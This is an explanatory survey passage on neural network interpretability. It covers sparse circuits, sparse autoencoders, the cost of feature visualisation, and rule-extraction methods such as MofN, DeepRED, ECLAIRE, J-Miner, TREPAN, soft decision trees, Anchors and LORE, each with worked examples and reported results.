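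The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. Much later, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Freezing the few parts that make up a circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depends on them.

A second circuit, which gave an even better test, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an error nobody had seen is stronger evidence of understanding than producing a convincing picture.

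Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and in use. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. So a developer can avoid some of the loss in ability by using more computation for a larger model, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

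Explaining each of three circuits also took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that large parts of the models remain unexplained. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

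A developer could instead keep the dense model and use a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task, and the researchers call these results preliminary. This approach does not change the dense model's performance, but someone must then show that the sparse model works in the same way.

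### Replacing activations with a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder leaves a network's accuracy unchanged when it is used only to analyse the network's activations. But its features explain the network's behaviour only to the extent that its reconstruction of those activations preserves the information later layers use. One way to check this is to feed the reconstruction to those layers in place of the original activations and measure how much worse the network's outputs become.

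The autoencoder in the earlier two-unit example loses weak signals. The two units represented a car as (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder's car feature subtracted 0.6 to avoid responding to cats. The autoencoder reconstructs a car at full strength perfectly. At 80% strength the activations are (0.48, 0.64), but the reconstruction is only (0.3, 0.4). At half strength all three features are zero, so the reconstruction is (0, 0). The original network might still have used that weak signal, for instance to recognise a car half hidden behind a tree.

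The missing part is the difference between the activations and their reconstruction, so it is easy to calculate. Adding it back restores the network's exact performance. But the autoencoder's features do not explain that part, so this gives up some transparency to keep the accuracy.

More features may reduce the error, but they also give people more to read. According to Gao and colleagues, one earlier method that built circuits from such features needed thousands of them and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

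### A network improved by looking at it

Pictures can also help make a network more accurate. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used pictures of features to find faults in the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. They corrected the design, and the new network was more accurate. As with Ming and colleagues' diabetes rules, the gain came from changing the network after the explanation had revealed a weakness. Making a network transparent does not always lead to such a gain, because there must be a fault to find and someone must know how to fix it.

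### The computation needed for the pictures

The cost of picturing a whole network is roughly

steps per run × runs per unit × number of units × 2

because every step needs one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. In their study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues used at least 2,500 steps per run. They also repeated the optimisation to find the highest setting of the diversity term at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. This took at least eight runs per unit.

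At these settings, visualising every channel in a network with 20,000 channels, slightly fewer than ResNet-50 has, would take at least 400 million steps, or 800 million passes. That is nearly three times the number of steps needed to train a network for 110 rounds on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which is about 140 million. The true ratio is higher because each visualisation step processes several pictures at once.

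The running times that Zimmermann and colleagues report lead to a similar conclusion. For most networks, 100 units took 25 graphics processors about 12 hours, or three processor-hours per unit. At that rate, 20,000 units would take the same processors 100 days. Newer processors would be faster, and skipping the search for the best diversity setting would avoid most of the computation. With Engstrom and colleagues' 200 steps and a single run per unit, the total falls to 4 million steps, a hundredth of the original figure. But this shorter procedure works only on a robust network, which takes more computation to train and is less accurate.

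Natural exemplars, which helped people more, also need far less computation. A single forward pass over the dataset records the activations of every unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this takes at most four processor-hours per network.

The electricity for all the pictures in the study cost about $300, while paying crowd workers to test 767 units cost around $12,000. At the same rate, testing all 20,000 units of one network would cost more than $300,000.

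## Extracting rules from a network's weights and units

Feature visualisation shows what parts of a network respond to, whereas rule extraction is meant to describe, in IF-THEN rules, how those parts combine to produce an answer. Decompositional methods, which use the network's weights or hidden units, usually first describe each unit with rules about its own inputs, then combine the rules for successive layers into rules that link the network's inputs to its answer. Both steps can produce far more rules than anyone could read, and much of the research has gone into preventing this.

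### Conjunctions, M-of-N rules and oblique rules

The simplest kind of rule is a conjunction, such as

IF x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₅ THEN class 1

which applies only when all its conditions hold. If an input is a number, the condition compares it with a threshold, as in "plasma glucose is above 176". An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example with the condition 4.6x₃ + 4.2x₆ − 4.5x₇ > −1.

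An M-of-N rule can be much shorter than the equivalent set of conjunctions. The rule "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" replaces 184,756 conjunctions of ten conditions each. Ordinary rules are special cases, since M = N gives a conjunction and M = 1 gives a list of alternatives.

Oblique rules are the closest to what a unit does, because both compute a weighted sum. Zilke points out that a single unit with weights of 1 and −1 can test whether one input is at least as large as another. To do the same, a decision tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold may need a separate threshold for every training example. But an oblique rule with hundreds of terms is no easier to read than the unit.

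### Searching for combinations that make a unit fire

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes subset search, the standard method at the time. It assumes that every unit is either on (activation 1) or off (activation 0). A unit then switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. The search looks for combinations of inputs that guarantee that the unit switches on, whatever the other inputs are.

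Take a unit that fires when

4a + 3b + 3c − 2d > 5

where each input is 0 or 1. The negative weight is easier to handle if e stands for "not d", so that e = 1 − d. The condition then becomes

4a + 3b + 3c + 2e > 7

Now no input can lower the sum, so a combination is sufficient if its own weights add up to more than 7. The search starts with the smallest combinations:

1. No single input is enough, since the largest weight is 4.
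2. No pair is enough. The best pairs, a with b and a with c, reach exactly 7.
3. All four groups of three are enough, with sums of 10, 9, 9 and 8.
4. All four inputs together are also enough, but this adds nothing new.

The result is four conjunctions:

- a AND b AND c
- a AND b AND NOT d
- a AND c AND NOT d
- b AND c AND NOT d

They are equivalent to a single M-of-N rule, "at least 3 of {a, b, c, not d}". The weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 are unequal, but the differences never affect whether this unit fires.

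A unit with n inputs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, because each input can be included or left out. This unit has up to 16, and a unit with 20 inputs has up to about a million. Programs therefore limit the number of conditions in a rule or the number of rules they collect, and may miss some of the combinations that make the unit fire.

Treating units as either on or off can also cause errors. If a and b are both 0.7 and the other inputs are 0, the sum is 4.9 and the unit does not fire. A rule that counts 0.7 as "on" would predict that it fires.

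### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik wanted to correct biologists' rules about DNA. They built the rules into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted the improved rules. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The original rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences. The network had 228 inputs, so extracting rules from a unit connected to all of them by exhaustive search would mean checking about 4 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

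Their method, MofN, avoids most of this search by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable:

1. Group the inputs of each unit by weight.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that do not affect whether the unit fires.
4. Retrain the thresholds, keeping the weights fixed, to compensate for these changes.
5. Turn each unit's remaining weights and threshold into a rule.
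6. Simplify the rule to M-of-N form where possible.

In one example of MofN, a unit has three inputs with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average weight of 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these values, the weak inputs never affect whether the unit activates. MofN removes them and produces the rule "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

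The subset search's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs per unit, while MofN's grows roughly with the cube of that number. MofN also produces much smaller rule sets. Even with a limit on the number of rules, Towell and Shavlik's version of the subset search extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from the promoter network. MofN extracted fewer rules than the biologists had started with.

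The MofN rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters. They matched it on 93% for a second task, finding where a gene switches between stretches that cells keep in its RNA copy and stretches that they cut out. Rules from the subset search matched the network on 87% and 86%, respectively. On new examples, the accuracy of the MofN rules did not differ significantly from the network's.

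However, the rules rarely reproduced the network's mistakes. When the network was wrong about a training example, the MofN rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task. This hardly affected the overall figures because the network made few mistakes on these examples, but the rules would help little in explaining why the network goes wrong.

MofN also depends on the weights falling into groups. Towell and Shavlik found loose groups in their own networks, but those networks had started out as rules, and an ordinary network may have no such groups. Because MofN retrains the thresholds, its rules describe a slightly altered network.

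### Rules that hold for whole ranges of values

*Extracting Rules from Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) introduced a method for networks whose units take any value, not just 0 or 1. The method, validity interval analysis, gives each input a range and works out which activations are possible throughout the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that it uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given limits. Zilke describes the method as starting from an example, widening the range of one input at random, and keeping the change if the rule still holds.

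For the unit with the condition 4a + 3b + 3c − 2d > 5, suppose a and b are at least 0.9, d is at most 0.1, and c can be anything from 0 to 1. The smallest possible sum is 3.6 + 2.7 + 0 − 0.2 = 6.1, so the unit certainly fires. If the lower limit for a and b drops to 0.8, the smallest sum is 5.4 and the unit still fires. At 0.7 it is 4.7, so the program goes back to 0.8. The result is the rule

IF a ≥ 0.8 AND b ≥ 0.8 AND d ≤ 0.1 THEN the unit fires

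The proof of this rule covers every combination of values in those ranges, including combinations that appear in no dataset. High fidelity on test examples cannot guarantee this.

The proof requires a new calculation through the network for each proposed change. The method can also fail to confirm a true rule, because it tracks each unit's range separately and ignores how units vary together. For example, if two hidden units both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone would allow any difference from −1 to 1. Thrun tested the method on a robot arm, a much smaller problem than those today's deep networks handle.

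### Substituting one layer's rules into the next

Rules for single units are written in terms of the previous layer's activations, which mean little to most readers. To get rules about the network's inputs, a program has to replace each condition on a hidden unit with rules for when that condition holds.

Zilke illustrates this with CRED, a method from 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED records the hidden activations for all the training examples and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Suppose the tree yields the rule

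IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

where h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. CRED then labels each training example according to whether h₂ is above 0.5, and trains a second tree to predict that label from the network's inputs. In Zilke's example, this gives three rules for h₂ > 0.5:

- i₀ > 0.5
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b

A third tree gives one rule for h₁ ≤ 0.6, namely i₀ ≤ 0.4. Combining each of the three rules with this one produces three candidates. The first is impossible, because i₀ cannot be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4. After the program removes it and drops redundant conditions, two rules remain:

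- IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = a THEN class 1
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = b THEN class 1

This example ends with few rules, but in a deeper network their number can grow very quickly. Suppose every rule has three conditions, and each condition is replaced by a choice of four rules with three conditions each. The first substitution turns a single rule into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, each with nine conditions. The second turns each of those into 4⁹ rules, almost 17 million in total. Many may be impossible or redundant, but the program has to check for this.

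Zilke's thesis introduced DeepRED, which extends CRED to networks with several hidden layers. He and two colleagues published the method in 2016. DeepRED works backwards from the network's output, one layer at a time. At each layer, it writes rules only for conditions that appear in the rules for the layer after it, so it leaves out hidden units that no rule uses. It reuses trees it has already trained, and deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions after each substitution.

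DeepRED can extract rules from networks with more than one hidden layer, but the time and memory it needs can still explode. Zilke gave each run up to 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory, and reports that DeepRED could not finish within those limits on many networks with only two hidden layers. He also warns that errors accumulate, because each tree only approximates the condition it describes, and the next layer's trees approximate the conditions in that approximation.

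### Replacing whole rules at once

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids this multiplication of rules. Like CRED, it first trains a tree to predict the network's answer from a hidden layer, but it then treats all the conditions of a rule as one. For the rule above, it labels each training example according to whether h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6 both hold, and trains a single tree to predict this label from the inputs. If that tree yields four rules, they replace the original rule. A rule with three conditions would also need only one such tree, so it too would become four rules rather than 64.

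ECLAIRE does this separately for each hidden layer and always goes straight back to the network's inputs, so it never builds one approximation on another through a chain of layers. It then puts all the rules together and lets them vote on the answer. Its running time grows at most in proportion to

d × N³ × m

where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples, and m the largest number of activations in any layer. Doubling the number of examples can therefore make it up to eight times slower, which is expensive but far better than exponential growth.

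Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that used a newer program for training decision trees. They also trained trees on the network's outputs alone, without using its hidden layers. The table gives each method's fidelity, followed by its average number of rules.

| Task | ECLAIRE | DeepRED | Network's answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial data) | 91.4% (87) | 88.1% (9,150) | 53.0% (1) |
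| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (4,141) | 93.0% (22) |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (599) | 89.3% (13) |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 87.4% (396) | 81.0% (5,143) | 85.4% (58) |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% (1,485) | 86.4% (263) | 94.1% (151) |
| Recognising 26 letters | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.1% (16,203) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as DeepRED on every task and usually needed far fewer rules. The exception on rule count was MiniBooNE (130,065 examples and a network with five hidden layers), where the researchers had to simplify DeepRED's trees drastically to finish within six hours.

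ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the last column. On the four medical and physics tasks, reading the hidden layers raised fidelity by at most two percentage points and required two to ten times as many rules. For MiniBooNE, it also took 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. On the letters, it made the rules less faithful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few training examples satisfy each intermediate rule for a tree to learn from them. When they let ECLAIRE also use rules trained directly on the network's inputs, its fidelity on the letters rose to 64.7%.

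The large advantage on XOR comes from data known to be hard for decision trees. Each of the 1,000 examples has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. Neither number helps predict the answer without the other, so a tree that splits on one input at a time gains nothing by starting with either. The network has already combined them in its hidden layers.

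### Keeping the layers separate

XOR also shows that rewriting a network as rules about its inputs can lose the network's compact structure. Zilke built a network by hand that computes whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so a correct conjunction has to include all eight. A complete set of conjunctions for "odd" therefore needs 128 rules with eight conditions each. The network needs only 20 hidden units because it first compares the inputs in pairs and then compares the results.

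Trieu and Son's system, xDNN(ASP), preserves such intermediate steps. It trains decision trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but leaves out the substitution. The result is a logic program, a set of rules that can refer to one another. The 25 weights and biases of their small XOR network, for instance, become a program of six rules, which amount to the following:

- The answer is 0 if unit A in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
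- Unit A is at most −0.372 if unit B in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- Unit B is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

Four of the six hidden units do not appear in the program. A reader of the program can follow how the network reaches its answer, which a rule about the inputs alone would not show.

Trieu and Son tested the system on the same kind of artificial XOR data with ten inputs. Across their five designs, the networks were between 95.1% and 96.3% accurate and the extracted programs between 92.6% and 94%, with the same design scoring highest on both. They cite 91.8% for ECLAIRE, but that figure comes from a different network, with three hidden layers instead of one. When they ran ECLAIRE on their own networks, its rules were less accurate than their program in every design. In one design, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from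 about 65% to 99.5% depending on how they split the data.

On a harder task, in which the answer depends on three of the ten inputs instead of two, the best program was 83.4% accurate, compared with 91.9% for its network. The gap between program and network grew from about two percentage points to more than eight.

These figures also leave uncertain how often the program and the network agree. Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean the ratio between the two accuracies, which doesn't measure agreement on individual cases. A network with 3.7% errors and a program with 6% errors could disagree on as few as 2.3% of cases, if the program repeats all the network's mistakes, or as many as 9.7%, if it repeats none. For the harder task, they could disagree on 8.5% to 24.7% of cases.

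Another baseline in the paper casts some doubt on the case for looking inside networks. Trieu and Son trained a decision tree directly on the XOR data, and it was 84.4% accurate, whereas the tree that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained with a different program did little better than guessing. Part of ECLAIRE's large advantage on XOR may therefore come from the choice of tree program. On the harder task, however, Trieu and Son's tree scored only 52.3%, far below the extracted program.

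The program also helped simplify the network. On the harder task, only a few of the 128 hidden units played a large part in the rules. Trieu and Son then trained a network with 10 hidden units, and it was as accurate as the original. But they acknowledge that a program grows in proportion to the network, which may make it hard to inspect by eye. They tested networks with a single hidden layer, so their results don't show how well the method works when errors can accumulate over many layers.

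### Turning image filters into logical symbols

Conditions in a rule are true or false, but each filter in a convolutional network produces a whole grid of activations, the channel. One simple way to turn a channel into a logical symbol is to take the highest activation in the grid and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a channel that responds to wheels has activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 4.2 in the four quarters of a photograph. With a threshold of 1, the symbol "wheel" is true. A rule could then be

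IF wheel AND window AND NOT wing THEN car

This discards the positions, so the rule would also apply to a photograph of a loose wheel leaning against a house with a window.

Someone also has to choose the name "wheel" by looking at optimised pictures or natural exemplars, so the problems with both carry over to the rule. For example, GoogLeNet's unit 55 responds to cats, foxes and cars, so its symbol would have no accurate short name. A rule that uses such a symbol could match the network perfectly and still mislead readers.

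In *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, Odense (2019) extracted M-of-N rules from the separate layers of convolutional and other deep networks. His method compares each input to a unit with a threshold, then searches for the M-of-N rule that best predicts when the unit is active. A setting controls how strongly the search favours simple rules over accurate ones. He drew the rules for one filter as small images, with white for conditions that should hold, black for conditions that should not, and grey for pixels the rule ignores.

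He found that, in general, only the last layer of a network could be described both simply and accurately. Errors in the rules for earlier layers also carry over into later ones. For example, if the rules for each of four layers were right 95% of the time and every error spread to the answer, all four together would be right only about 81% of the time.

Odense therefore combined rules describing how the last layer reaches its answer from the hidden units before it with maps showing which regions of the image activate those units. A user can see which of these units determined the answer and what part of the image activated them. The combination does not explain how the earlier layers recognised anything, which is most of what an image network does.

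### Rules from inside a language model

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, take a similar approach to language models that classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary messages. They look for a few internal events from which a short rule can predict the model's answer, rather than trying to describe every layer.

To find events with readable names, J-Miner translates the activations at each token into words from the model's own vocabulary. It estimates how the activations would affect the model's last layer and lists the words they favour most. An event such as "bad" counts as present if that word is on the list for any token, in any of the layers examined. The method then works as follows:

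1. Run a set of texts through the model and record its answers and the events.
2. For each event, calculate how much more often it occurs with one answer than with the other.
3. Keep the events with the largest differences, usually 16.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the model's answer from these events.

The usual rule is a scorecard:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

where c is 1 if the event is present and 0 if not. The rule chooses one class if the score is above zero and the other class if it is not. This is an oblique rule, with the same form as the condition 4a + 3b + 3c − 2d > 5. J-Miner can also produce a combination of AND, OR and NOT with at most five conditions.

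An event named after a word can occur in a text that doesn't contain that word. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the event "amazing" occurs at the word "soooo", and the event "worse" is also present. The negative weights for "bad" and "worse" outweigh the positive weight for "amazing", so the rule, like the model, classifies the sentence as negative. On average, only about 10% of the events occurred in texts that contained the word itself.

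Gao and colleagues tested the method on six two-class tasks, using fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. On average, a rule with a single event matched the model's answer in 76.7% of cases, and a scorecard with 16 events matched it in 88.8%. Always choosing the model's more common answer would have matched it in 50% to 57% of cases. Scorecards based on 16 words from the text averaged 71.7%, so the internal events carry information that the words alone do not.

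Fidelity varied widely between tasks, from 98.3% for spam to 75.0% for sarcasm, plausibly because a few events can represent "this message offers cash" better than they can represent irony. On a hate speech task with more than two classes, the scorecard reached only 66.0%, barely more than the 65.3% for words from the text.

Like the rules from the DNA networks, J-Miner's rules are less reliable where the model is wrong. In 281 test cases that the model got wrong, the rules gave the same answer as the model 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues kept the same events but fitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the model's, average fidelity was still 88.7%, and the rules repeated 63.7% of the model's mistakes. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the choice of events and from the model usually being right, while the fitted weights add little that is specific to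 the model.

To check whether the events matter to the model, the researchers deleted the words at which the most influential event occurred. This moved the model's score in the direction the rule predicted more often than deleting the same number of random words did, by 12 percentage points on average. In one text that the model had classified as toxic, the event "hate" occurred at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words changed the answer to "not toxic", whereas deleting two random words did not. But deleting "dark" and "shameless" also removed three other events, so the test cannot show that "hate" alone was responsible.

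A rule can match a model's answers more often while representing its internal events less well. In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict the 16 events from the text, then applied the same fixed scorecards to its predictions. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the small model predicted all 16 events correctly for only 18% of the texts. When they also trained it to imitate the original model's answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its event predictions became less accurate.

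## Extracting rules from a network's answers

People can extract rules from a network without looking inside it. They give it many inputs, record its answers, and train a decision tree or rule list to predict those answers. Researchers call this pedagogical extraction, and Ming and colleagues used it to produce their diabetes rules.

The tree learns from the network's answers rather than the true ones, so any disagreement between the tree and the network is a defect of the rules, even if the rules happen to be right. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) makes this point about a tree trained this way for a network that classifies the nodes of a graph.

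Pedagogical extraction works on any model that answers queries, including one whose workings a company keeps secret. The user can also create as many training examples as they want, because the network labels them. For example, the network can predict whether an invented patient has diabetes, and the decision tree only has to learn that prediction, so no real diagnosis is needed.

Rules extracted from a network's answers do not show how the network reaches those answers, and may use different inputs from the network, as in Rudin's example of a model that predicts rearrest. Ignoring the network's internals can also make a good decision tree harder to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a method that uses a network's activations to find a decision tree, and proves that it is faster than the best known methods that use only data or queries. The proof assumes that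 a weighted sum of activations can represent each path through the tree, which may not be true of ordinary networks. ECLAIRE, a rule-extraction method, gained little fidelity on real data by reading the hidden layers.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which can extract a decision tree from a network of any design. A decision tree is a series of tests that sends each input along one branch or another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Ordinary programs build the tree from training examples and soon run short of them. If 400 examples split evenly four times, only 25 remain at each node. TREPAN gets round this by querying the network about new inputs:

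1. Record the network's answers for all the training examples, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a further test could raise fidelity most.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, generate more at random and record the network's answers for them.
4. Replace the leaf with an M-of-N test that separates the network's answers well.
5. Check whether each new leaf needs further tests, and return to step 2.

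To choose a leaf, TREPAN calculates

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those for which the leaf gives the network's answer. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first, because it accounts for more of the tree's disagreements with the network.

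The generated inputs must satisfy all the tests on the way to the leaf. TREPAN draws each value separately, according to how common it is in the training data. This keeps individual values realistic but not their combinations, so it could generate a 21-year-old patient with ten previous pregnancies. Part of the tree may therefore describe how the network classifies patients who could hardly exist.

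To build an M-of-N test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once there is 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs that reach the leaf. Users can also limit the number of tests, and Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15.

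They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the true answers:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree (TREPAN / C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
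| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

Replacing the network with the tree would lower accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. The TREPAN trees were still more accurate than trees learned from the data alone, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The M-of-N tests do not explain this advantage, since a program that learned such tests from the data was also less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks.

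TREPAN's trees had fewer tests, but one M-of-N test can list many conditions. The trees had more conditions than C4.5's on every task except protein-coding DNA, where they had 36 against 155. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for readability and did not test whether people understood the trees. Their networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units.

TREPAN chooses tests one at a time and does not revisit its choices. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests giving the network's answers as targets to programs that search for the best possible tree of a limited size. This would show how much fidelity is lost because of TREPAN's search and how much because the tree is small. High fidelity still would not guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple surrogate closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance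 costs but was worse at predicting the actual costs.

### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) suggested giving up on explaining a network through its individual hidden units. They objected to feature visualisation because an optimised image is only one of many inputs that may activate a unit in the same way. They proposed using the network to train a decision tree, then using the tree instead of the network.

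In a soft decision tree, each test gives a probability rather than a definite yes or no. An input x goes to the right with probability

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

where w·x + b is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. A larger β makes the decision sharper. If the weighted sum plus the constant is 2, the probability is 88% for β = 1 and 99.8% for β = 3.

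Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's prediction comes from the most likely leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then need all 255 tests in a tree of depth eight, instead of the eight on one path.

Since the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train all the tests together. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree to match a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities. These "soft" targets contain more information than the labels alone. If a network gives a badly written 3 a 25% chance of being an 8, the tree can learn that the two digits look alike.

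| Task | Network accuracy | Soft tree trained with the network's outputs | Soft tree trained on the data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Capital letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Outcomes of Connect Four games | not reported | 80.60% | 78.63% |

For the digits, training the tree on the network's outputs closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. For the letters, this training closed only about a sixth of the gap.

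The tests are oblique rules. For the digits, each test has 784 weights, one per pixel, which people can view as an image. One test separates 3s from 8s by checking the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In Connect Four, the first test separates games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Weights for data without a spatial layout, such as the measurements used for the letters, are harder to read.

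Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, and they did not need to for their purpose. If the tree makes the decisions, its tests correctly describe how the system in use works, though the tree is less accurate than the network.

### Anchors

A small decision tree may be unable to match a large network on every input. Local methods try to match the network only on inputs close to a single case. Only three of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were local.

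*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a method for finding a few conditions that are almost always enough to determine the network's answer, whatever the rest of the input contains. For example, if a network classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and almost always does the same for similar sentences containing "not" and "bad", those two words are the anchor.

To find an anchor, the program creates altered versions of the case. In a sentence, it replaces some words with similar ones. In a table, it keeps the values that the rule mentions and takes the others from real data. In a photograph, it keeps some regions and covers the rest with another image. It then estimates two quantities:

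- coverage: the share of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule
- precision: the share of the inputs satisfying the rule for which the network gives the same answer as in the original case

Suppose 200 of 1,000 altered inputs satisfy a rule, and the network gives the original answer for 194 of those 200. The rule has a coverage of 20% and a precision of 97%.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. It concentrates its queries on candidates whose ranking is still uncertain. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that very probably have a precision of at least 95%.

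A rule that lists every detail of the case is always precise, but it applies to almost nothing else. Cases close to the boundary between two answers can lead to such rules. A model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for his case included nine of his twelve recorded attributes.

Even ordinary anchors can be narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The average anchor applied to 7.6% of cases when predicting income, 16.6% for loans and 1.1% for rearrest. Their precision was between 93% and 97%. A well-chosen set of anchors covers more. For another type of model, ten anchors covered about half the cases.

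Anchors helped people predict a network's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict how a network would answer questions about two pictures. After seeing one anchor for each picture, the students were right 93% and 99% of the time, compared with 62% and 68% without an explanation. These figures exclude questions that the students answered with "I don't know". With anchors, they made a prediction for only about three questions in ten, but they could usually tell when they knew enough to make one.

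### LORE

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) wanted to explain both why a person received a decision and what would have changed it. Their method, LORE, trains a small decision tree on about 1,000 artificial cases similar to the one being explained. The network gives half of them the same answer as the original case and half a different one, so the tree has examples from both sides of the decision boundary.

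LORE creates the neighbours by simulated evolution. It starts with copies of the case, changes and recombines their values over ten generations, and favours those with the highest fitness. For neighbours that should receive the same answer, the fitness is

[1 if the answer is the same] + (1 − distance) − [1 if the neighbour is an exact copy]

A neighbour with the same answer at a distance of 0.2 scores 1.8. A closer neighbour, at 0.1, with a different answer scores 0.9, and an exact copy scores 1. For the other half, the program rewards a different answer instead.

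In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path through the tree gives the rule

IF age ≤ 25 AND job = clerk AND income ≤ 900 THEN deny

LORE then looks for the paths to "grant" that require the fewest changes. One requires an income above 900, and the other requires a different kind of job. Researchers call these counterfactual rules.

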